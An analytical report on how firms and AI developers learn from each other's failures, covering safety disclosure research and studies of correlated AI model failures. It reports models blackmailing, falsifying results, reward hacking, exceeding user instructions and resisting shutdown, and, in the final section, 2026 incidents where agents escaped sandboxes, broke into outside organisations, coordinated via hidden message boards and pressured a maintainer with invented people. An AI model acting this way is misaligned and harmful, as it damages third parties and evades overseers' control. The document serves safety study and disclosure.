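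The notice also gives no affected or fixed version numbers, which are much of what makes an ordinary CVE record useful. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low severity on their own but thought their presence in so many systems increased the risk. Standard severity scores measure damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it isn't obvious how to score a chatbot that works normally while giving someone dangerous advice.

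A developer may also struggle to show that it has fixed the problem. Retraining can make a behaviour rarer without removing it, or remove it for one wording of a request but not another. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of attempts before retraining, and testers then try 100 times without seeing the behaviour again. If retraining had changed nothing, they would have had a 13% chance of that result (0.98¹⁰⁰). They would need about 150 clean attempts to bring the chance below 5%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000, and this assumes the tests resemble real use.

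Cattell and Ghosh (2024) propose a separate process for such problems, called *coordinated flaw disclosure*. They argue that a report about a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical standard, because a single bad answer may not show a general flaw. The process would also cover problems, such as bias, that fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and programmes at each developer that accept a wide range of reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Because some flaws affect several companies' models, it also calls for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

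Such a system would do routinely what CERT/CC did for the two jailbreaks. It would help most with weaknesses that outsiders can find by using a public chatbot. Outsiders are much less likely to find a failure that occurs during a company's internal tests, perhaps in a model it hasn't released, so other developers would still depend on that company to report it.

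## Do firms learn from other firms' failures?

After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives this as an example of how unevenly airlines learn. Both airlines flew the Concorde, so the advice applied directly to Air France.

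One case can't show how often firms learn from each other's failures, so researchers have tried to measure whether accidents, recalls or bankruptcies become rarer at one firm after failures at others. The results are mixed, and an apparent effect often has explanations other than learning.

### What else could lower the accident rate

An industry can become safer because of new rules or better technology, even if firms ignore each other's accidents. It can also look safer because its worst firms have closed. Suppose eight firms each have one accident a year and two careless firms each have six, for an average of two. If the careless firms go bankrupt, the average falls to one even though no firm has learned anything.

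Haunschild and Sullivan dealt with the last problem by following individual airlines over time. They studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997, and adjusted for each airline's size, age, profits and recent accidents. They used the total miles the whole industry had flown as a proxy for other airlines' experience.

For airlines with varied fleets, a 10% increase in that total was associated with about 0.27 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, roughly a tenth of those airlines' average rate of 2.82. In a stricter model that compared each airline only with itself, the drop was about 0.71. Airlines that flew only one or a few types of aircraft showed no significant effect.

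This is weak evidence that warnings work, because miles flown doesn't count other airlines' accidents or the warnings about them. The total also rises every year, while technology improves and regulators add rules, and Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They suggest that airlines with varied fleets may have better access to industry information and staff who analyse it, but that regulators may also put more pressure on these airlines.

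The evidence from nuclear power has a similar problem. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found that accidents costing more than $20 million have become rarer since the 1970s, with a significant drop after Chernobyl in 1986. They expect the rate to stay at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide. In a University of Sussex news article, Wheatley says the industry's responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a detectable benefit but did not rule out extreme disasters such as Fukushima.

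Those responses included much more than reading about the accidents. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats Three Mile Island as a natural experiment because it caused a sudden, permanent increase in the intensity of NRC regulation. Plants may have become safer because the NRC made them change. That would be a success for the regulator, but it wouldn't show that notices requiring no reply have the same effect.

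### Which failures firms learn from

Studies of banks and food companies measure other firms' failures more directly, and they reach different conclusions.

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks and savings institutions had failed or nearly failed. They found that banks did learn from these events, and learned more from local ones.

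A local bank's failure could also help its neighbours survive by leaving them its customers. This is a serious alternative explanation, but it works less well for near-failures, because a bank that recovers is still a competitor. A near-failure might instead prompt regulators to look harder at other banks in the area.

*Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* (Hall and Johnson‐Hall, 2017) studied 125 publicly traded US food companies from 2004 to 2013. A company's own quality failures, and those of its suppliers, reduced its likelihood of later recalls. Recalls elsewhere in the industry had no significant effect on average, although they seemed to strengthen the effect of a company's own failures. Perhaps managers take a rival's recall more seriously if they have recently had one themselves.

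The type of failure may partly explain why food companies learned less from each other than banks did. Food recalls happen because a product didn't meet its specification, not because its design was bad, so a rival's contaminated batch may be little evidence of a problem at another company's factory. But companies that share a supplier can have the same problem. In 2009, contaminated ingredients from the Peanut Corporation of America affected about 3,900 products at more than 200 companies and caused at least nine deaths.

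Learning is harder to detect when a bad ingredient causes many companies to recall products at once. Recalls at any one company then tend to rise with recalls across the industry, which could hide a real benefit from learning. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that learns to check its products more carefully may find more reasons to recall them.

### Finding learning in random numbers

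Some of the research on learning from failure has a more basic statistical problem. Researchers often predict an organisation's next result from its running totals of past successes and failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared experience of success with experience of failure among organisations that launch rockets. Its main finding, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), was that organisations learned more from failure than from success and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

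*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the common method on simulated data. An imaginary organisation made 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so it never learned anything. But in one simulation the method produced an estimate that each past failure reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the entire risk. That result was statistically significant, as were the results of most repeats of the simulation.

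This happens because the attempts that share the same number of earlier failures form a run of successes ending in a single failure. Within each run, failure therefore appears to become more likely as successes accumulate. Since the overall failure rate is flat, the calculation offsets this apparent rise by showing a benefit from past failures that doesn't exist.

The researchers then used records of more than 111,000 US liver transplants. The common method again produced strong evidence of learning, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it gave in random data. They also ran a simpler test by looking at the next operation after a failure. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day too, compared with a normal risk of roughly 1.1%. So there was no sign that surgical teams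 learned quickly from a death.

The earlier studies may still be right despite this criticism, because their adjustments may reduce the problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study and the airline study among those with similar models. The airline study may be less vulnerable because it counted an airline's own accidents over only the previous three years, and the critics recommend a fixed window like this as part of the remedy. However, its measure of industry experience was a running total.

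### "It couldn't happen here"

Even a firm that reads a warning may decide that it doesn't apply. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) publishes accounts of medication errors so that other hospitals can avoid them. ISMP's *Using Information From External Errors to Signal a “Clear and Present Danger”* describes several biases that encourage people to dismiss such warnings. People tend to credit their own good results to skill, and to blame other people's mistakes on carelessness rather than circumstances. They do this more when the outcome is severe, so a death can be especially hard to learn from.

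This is compatible with the nuclear data, where the accident rate dropped after Chernobyl, the worst accident. Chernobyl was so severe that governments and the whole industry responded to it, while a single death in another hospital may get a manager's sympathy without leading to any review.

As evidence for its argument, ISMP points out that the same fatal errors keep happening despite its repeated warnings. For example, patients still die after taking too much methotrexate, an arthritis drug that should be taken weekly. These deaths show that the warnings don't prevent every error, but we can't tell from them how many errors the warnings do prevent. ISMP takes the biases it describes from general psychology, not from measurements of how hospitals respond to warnings.

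Haunschild and Sullivan provide some quantitative evidence about blame, though it concerns airlines' own accidents. Airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and fewer pilot errors. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

The researchers think this is because varied accidents are harder to blame on one careless person. An airline executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing the aircraft and a maintenance crew that forgot to replace engine covers. The two accidents looked unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both. The researchers couldn't rule out that pilots simply learn more from varied accidents, and they found no such benefit at the largest airlines.

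Managers can be right to dismiss a warning. A hospital that never treats children, for example, doesn't need to act on a warning about sedating them. But managers make a mistake when they decide that the other firm was different before checking whether the difference matters. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* argues that people see many peculiarities in a rare event and are unlikely to learn from it if they think they have nothing to learn. Regulators can make the same mistake, as when a senior FAA official called the Lion Air crash a "one off" months after the 737 MAX directive.

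Organisations also forget. According to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, the chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz argued in *Organisations Have No Memory* that industrial accidents are not caused by a lack of knowledge about how to prevent them. The airline data are partly consistent with forgetting. Haunschild and Sullivan's models worked better when they counted only an airline's accidents from the last three years, giving the older of these less weight, than when they counted its whole record.

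### Too many warnings

Firms can also have good reason to ignore some warnings when they receive too many. Suppose a firm has time to investigate 20 notices a year. If a regulator sends 20, and 10 of them reveal a real problem at that firm, the firm will find all 10. If the regulator sends 100, and 15 reveal a real problem but the firm can't tell which, it will find only three on average, even though the regulator sent more useful warnings.

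The firm may then become less willing to investigate at all. If a check costs $10,000 and finding a fault saves $1 million, the check is worthwhile as long as more than 1 notice in 100 reveals a fault. Below that, a firm that considers only its own costs will stop checking, even though a few of the notices may be important. (These figures are invented.)

The best measured support for the idea that too many notices reduce learning is indirect. Hall and Johnson-Hall found that food companies learned less from additional failures when they already had many, both in their own operations and at suppliers. They suggest that the amount and variety of information may have overwhelmed the companies. The study covered failures that companies had to deal with directly, not notices about competitors. Such notices, which are easier to ignore, quite plausibly have a similar effect, but the study didn't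 measure this.

### Making firms respond

A regulator can try to overcome these problems by requiring each firm to say whether it has the fault and what it will do about it. Each firm then has to check, and the regulator can see which ones haven't. After Byron, this was how the NRC learned that almost every plant had the same weakness.

Health care has gone less far. Lean Blog's *What If Every Hospital Learned From Every Other Hospital’s Safety Incidents?* (2026) looks for a country where an incident at one hospital obliges all the others to learn from it. It concludes that no country quite does this, though Denmark and England each do part of it. In the United States, according to ISMP, federal guidelines require hospital pharmacies to "be aware of external alerts", which a pharmacist can do without changing anything.

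Requiring firms to reply to a warning doesn't guarantee that they check properly. Davis-Besse's owner had to answer the NRC's letter about boric acid, but acid still ate through the reactor's lid. ISMP warns that staff may treat a review as a formality and overlook evidence of trouble. Replies also take time, so a regulator that demands one for every notice could make the overload worse. Regulators would do better to demand replies only for serious problems that many firms may share, and to ask for evidence such as test results instead of a general assurance.

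The case for compulsory replies rests mainly on examples like Byron. A stronger test would compare similar firms that did and didn't have to reply, and count later failures of the kind the warning described. Counting other failures as well would help rule out a general improvement in safety. If the failure in the warning fell by 40% and other failures fell by 25%, probably only the difference of 15 percentage points could be attributed to the warning.

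### What to put in a warning

The research supports some practical advice on writing warnings, although none of these studies compared different versions of the same warning. In one ISMP case, a trauma patient who was not on a ventilator died after a doctor entered an order for vecuronium, a paralysing drug, in the wrong patient's electronic record. Managers could easily dismiss a warning that described only the doctor's mistake, because most believe that their own doctors are more careful.

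A better warning would have hospitals test whether their software accepts an order for a paralysing drug when the patient isn't on a ventilator. This moves attention from the doctor to the conditions that let the mistake kill someone. The hospital can also run the test in a few minutes, instead of relying on the manager's opinion about whether the hospital is different.

The regulator should state in the warning which features make a firm vulnerable, such as a particular type of ordering system, so that firms without them can safely ignore it. If several incidents have the same underlying cause, the regulator should describe them together, as the airline with two seemingly unrelated accidents had to do for itself. The food study also suggests asking firms to search their own records for smaller versions of the problem, since other companies' recalls seemed to matter more to firms that had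 failures of their own. Organisations forget, so the regulator may need to repeat the most important warnings every few years.

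## Does a failure in one AI model predict the same failure in rivals?

A warning about a rival's AI model is useful to a developer only if its own model tends to fail in the same ways. The evidence suggests models from different developers give many of the same wrong answers. They also show some of the same kinds of harmful behaviour, but at very different rates, and a few failures found in one developer's models rarely appear in others'.

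### When a warning is worth a check

Suppose developer A finds a particular failure in its model, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and developer B wants to know whether to look for the same failure in its own model. A's report gives B a new reason to check only if the failure is more likely in B's model, given that A's model has it, than B estimated before the report. The probability can even be lower than that estimate if engineers deliberately build the two systems differently, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes in discussing AI systems that write software and others that check it.

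Checking costs money, so B needs a rule for when to bother:

[P(F in B given F in A) − P(F in B)] × harm avoided > cost of checking

The estimate of harm avoided should allow for the chance that the check misses the failure or the fix doesn't work. As an invented example, suppose the harm avoided, after that allowance, is $1 million and a check costs $50,000. If the report raises B's estimate of the chance that it has the same failure from 2% to 12%, the added 10 points are worth $100,000 and B should check. If the report raises the estimate only to 4%, the added 2 points are worth $20,000 and B shouldn't check.

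(The rule is slightly too strict, because a check also catches failures that B would have had anyway. In borderline cases B should multiply the harm by the full 12% or 4%. But if the base rate alone justified a check, B should have done one without waiting for a warning.)

A's report can be informative even if the two developers share nothing, because B may not know whether F is common or rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one kind of failure in ten is common and affects half of all models, while the other nine affect 2% of models each. Before any report, the chance that B's model has F is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8%. The chance that both models have it is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 2.5%. Once A reports F, the chance that B's model has it rises to 2.5/6.8, or about 37%.

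### How models come to share failures

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that one reason is their overlapping training data, which includes large parts of the public internet. It also suggests that training on people's ratings may give models similar habits, and that their basic architecture is much the same.

Similar training methods can have this effect too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard problems and found that nearly all of them tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. The paper blames *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on practice tasks that left the answers within reach. Several developers could make this mistake independently. (The experiment did not include OpenAI's models.)

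Some developers also train models on another model's outputs, and many use the same contractors and tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI, lists risks that developers may share: poisoned training data, attacks that get past many models' safeguards, and flaws in the common protocols that connect AI agents to other software.

Models also differ because each large developer usually trains its own base model, gives it different further training and adds its own safeguards. The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, can also affect how the model behaves. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its user's instructions in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Anthropic's. A failure that a developer reports may therefore be due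 to its harness as much as its model.

### Shared wrong answers

The largest comparisons use multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of 12,032 questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

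Two models from the same company agreed more, by 7 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

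These figures don't quite answer B's question, because they start from cases where both models are wrong, and B doesn't yet know that its own model is. A measure called *error consistency* comes closer:

Error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models, A and B, agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both must then be wrong on 5.5% of questions, so B is wrong on 55% of the questions A gets wrong, compared with 10% of all questions.

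In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and took into account the probability that each model assigned to each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this trend has continued, warnings between leading developers should be more useful now than at the time of the study.

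There is less evidence for open-ended questions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for questions about meeting transcripts that AI assistants answer badly. It found failures in 5.2% of its questions to GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Between 17% and 67% of the failures in one model recurred in another, depending on which model the failures came from and which model they were tested on.

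The chance that a rival model shares a reported failure depends on which model the report is about, because models fail at different rates. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. If both models failed on the same 3% of questions (an invented figure), GPT-4.1-mini would share 58% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures, but GPT-5.2-chat would share only 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Other things equal, a developer should worry more about a report from a rival whose model rarely fails.

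*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is about twice as many as would be predicted from how often pairs of models fail on the same problem. A few of the 17 questions might be faulty.

Switching to a different company's model may not protect much more against shared failures than switching to a different model from the same company. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had one AI agent hand work to another in 18,000 trials. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 36.3% of trials, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Giving one agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference. Similarly, in market simulations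 in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), using models from more providers did not remove the main cause of correlated failures.

Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models, since some questions are hard for any model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore counts only joint failures beyond what task difficulty would explain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline.

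That is a serious objection to the claim that developers are all building much the same model, but it matters less for warnings. B wants to know whether its own model will fail, and it needs to fix the failure even if the task is hard for everyone. Difficulty makes A's report redundant only if B already knew about it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, for example, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation probably arises because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, and people already know surprises are hard to predict.

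### Harmful behaviour by agents

A model can answer questions correctly and still behave badly, so shared wrong answers are a poor guide to behaviour such as fraud or blackmail. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Blackmail rates reached 96%, according to *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026). But when Cooper and Velásquez reran two of the scenarios on newer models, the models mostly refused to do anything harmful. Developers may have fixed the problem after the results became public, in which case the warning worked. The newer models may also have learned to recognise a famous test.

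Later tests show large differences between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on workplace tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and one model rewrote the lab results of 25 who did not. Across all tasks, the share of runs with serious violations was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

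Anthropic should therefore treat a rival's failure as weaker evidence about its own model than xAI should, though still as some evidence. Claude failed in none of the 40 scenarios tested, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8%.

The situation mattered at least as much as the model. In two of the scenarios, an agent had to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold and then write a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. If A had reported only that its model "falsified research data", B could easily have tested the grant scenario and found almost no violations.

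Results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5 on the same scenarios. A developer that checks for a rival's failure and finds nothing should repeat the check on its next model.

A good score on one test also does not predict a good score on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on the workplace tasks, but in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) only 2.5% of its cases involved unauthorised actions that outsiders could see, compared with 14.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to cheat at one kind of game did not predict its behaviour in another.

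Differences between one developer's own models can be as large as those between companies. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. All 13 models sent some emails that were false, manipulative, threatening or collusive, at rates from 3.5% to 38.1%. The typical spread (standard deviation) was 10 percentage points among models from the same developer, but only 2 among the developers' averages. Averages vary less than single models, but with three to five models per developer, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 5 points among the averages, so these results show no sign that the developer mattered.

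A model's training method may explain more about its failures than which company made it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the same company trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Rivals would learn more from a warning that described this training than from one that only named DeepSeek.

Some alarming behaviour may occur in very few models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested whether thirteen models would resist being shut down partway through a list of maths problems. The paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against a widespread tendency to resist.

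The study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest thing to a trial of incident reports. They collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent exceeded its user's instructions, and turned them into 286 tests by varying the setting, the pressure on the agent and the possible harm. They ran every test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. All four models overstepped, at average rates between 15.4% and 23.7%.

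So incidents involving some agents did help researchers find the same kind of failure in other companies' models. The averages don't show how often all four failed the same test, which is closer to what B needs to know. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) partly answers this for less harmful failures. It used one model's recorded steps to predict, with moderate success, when another would fail at the same tasks. Part of what it missed was specific to each model.

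### Weaknesses in safeguards

Weaknesses in safeguards seem to carry over between models more reliably, as with the two jailbreaks that CERT/CC reported in 2025, partly because an attacker who finds one can try it on every other product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests an underlying reason, that separately developed models may come to process information in similar ways.

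The rates still differ between models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 87 included malicious instructions planted where the agent would read them. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 11.7% of these runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 16.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 17.2% and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in 24.9%. An attack that works on one of these models is therefore worth trying on the others, but one failed attempt wouldn't show that a model is safe.

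Models overstepped more often in matched versions of these tests that replaced the attack with ordinary pressures (23.5% on average, compared with 17.6%). Developers may have trained their models harder against attacks. If so, a warning about an agent that overstepped while trying to be helpful could be more valuable than one about an attack, because developers are less likely to be looking for that failure.

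### Traits hidden in training data

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the clearest example of a problem that mostly stays within one family of models. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then tends to prefer owls too. A developer's model might in principle pick up a harmful trait this way, from data that looks safe.

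*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. But it occurs mainly when the teacher and student models started from the same base model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base can imitate those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, which also makes it prefer owls. A student with a different base represents owls differently, so training on the numbers doesn't shift it toward preferring them. To test this, the researchers shifted a second model, OLMo, in its own direction for each trait, and it became worse at predicting the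 numbers Qwen had written with that trait.

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass from teacher to student. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. Blank and colleagues got the effect only with low-rank training, which saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tried eight new kinds of training task on one Qwen model, and animal preferences passed to the student in all of them.

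The risk is therefore greatest for companies that build on the same open model, much as medical devices based on a recalled device are more likely to be recalled themselves. It is much smaller for a rival with its own base model. This difference applies only to hidden traits. If A's model openly writes bad advice and B trains on that text, B's model could learn to give bad advice whichever base model it uses.

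### What each kind of warning should contain

The table sorts failures by how well they seem to carry over to rival models. The boundaries between categories are a matter of judgement, especially for harmful behaviour, where few studies have compared different developers' models case by case.

| Carries over | Examples | What the warning should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Well | A flaw in a shared tool or dataset; an attack that already works on several models; a task that is hard for every model | The component and its version, or the type of task; a way to test for the failure; any known fix |
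| Partly | Exceeding instructions; cheating on tests; falsifying results to meet a target | The exact task, tools, permissions and instructions; the number of attempts and failures; any suspected cause in training |
| Hardly | A hidden trait from another model's outputs; odd behaviour that tests of several other models did not reproduce | The base model and training data, so that the few firms that share them can check |

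Warnings about the middle group need the most detail, because B can't look up whether it uses the same component. B can use the number of failures and attempts to estimate how many trials it needs. If the warning also gives a suspected cause, B can look for the same mistake in its own training, even if its model passes the test.

A developer often won't know at first which group its failure belongs to, but it or a regulator can find out by testing a few other models before sending the warning. In the earlier invented example, A's report raised B's chance of having the failure from 6.8% to 37%. If a third model also had the failure, B's chance would rise to 49%. If five other models reliably passed the test, B's chance would fall to about 6%, and most developers could safely ignore the report.

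This works only for failures that an outsider can reproduce with a publicly available model. It would help much less with failures that depend on a company's internal test set-up, like the 2026 incidents at several developers. For those, A would have to describe its set-up and B would have to inspect its own.

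## How AI developers learned of each other's 2026 test escapes

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an internal test, and Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar escapes. These events began on 16 July with *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure reports that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the agent, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

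OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff stopped a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym after a security alert. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

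Anthropic began its search on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at a test) in which Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

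| Date (2026) | Who learned | What they learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public, including OpenAI | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 21 July | The public, including Anthropic | The agent ran on OpenAI's models | OpenAI's announcement |
| 27 July | Irregular, a testing contractor | Claude had reached the internet from its tests | Private notice from Anthropic |
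| 29 July | OpenAI | Its models had done the same in Irregular's tests | Private notice from Irregular |
| End of July | Google | Its Gemini model had broken into three companies | Private notice |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic's announcement |
| 3 August | OpenAI | Its model had gone out of bounds in a British government test | Private notice from the testers |
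| 5 August | The public | Meta's model had broken into a company | Press report, then Meta's confirmation |
| 7 August | The public | Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its sandbox | The tester's post and press reports |
| 18 September | The public | Google's three cases | Google's reply to a newspaper |

### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI's blog post and technical report of 26 August together show that the company had warning signs for about two months before the intrusion was traced to its models.

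| Date (2026) | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied software | None recorded |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this at about that time |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
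| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service, which failed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | None until the alert on 19 July |

The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using the service as a message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. As at Three Mile Island, the people who could have stopped the problem had not heard about it, although others in the organisation had seen it.

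OpenAI concedes in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but writes in the technical report only that they "could have". The stronger wording seems right for the June alert, since staff had already linked the activity to a particular run and had two weeks to act before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is harder to defend for the earliest sign, a file that an agent wrote to the service on 20 April, because that file would have meant little to anyone at the time.

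OpenAI also had automated monitors that would probably have caught the agents. It used them to read models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

### Finding six runs in 141,006

Anthropic would probably not have found its incidents through routine spot checks. If staff had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, their chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

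1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

They would have needed to check about 15,400 runs for an even chance of finding an affected one, and about 55,400 for a 95% chance. These figures are for a reviewer who recognises every affected run on reading it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that this is difficult because models in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack things, so almost everything in the logs looks suspicious, and because the models usually went astray only after hundreds of steps. If reviewers had recognised an affected run half the time, a check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one.

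After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic knew to look for test runs that had contacted the internet when they should not have been able to. Suppose an automated search for such contact had flagged 500 runs (an invented number), including all six. Someone who read 100 of the flagged runs, chosen at random, would have had a 74% chance of finding at least one of the six.

Anthropic could have run such a search at any time, but it had no reason to because it believed that the tests had no internet connection, and had told Claude so. OpenAI's announcement may also have helped by making the subject urgent, since a developer that expects questions from journalists has a motive to search its records. Anthropic found the escapes within two days, after missing them for about three months.

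The warning did not prevent a similar failure at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI's announcement, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

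Affected runs were common enough here that a random check of 30 would have found one about 95% of the time. UK AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Because the access was intentional, its testers may have thought that a warning about models escaping from sealed tests did not apply to them.

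### Similar behaviour, different causes

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents looked alike from outside, but the models got onto the internet in different ways. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get past controls, while Claude used a connection left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, though it acknowledges that the distinction isn't sharp.

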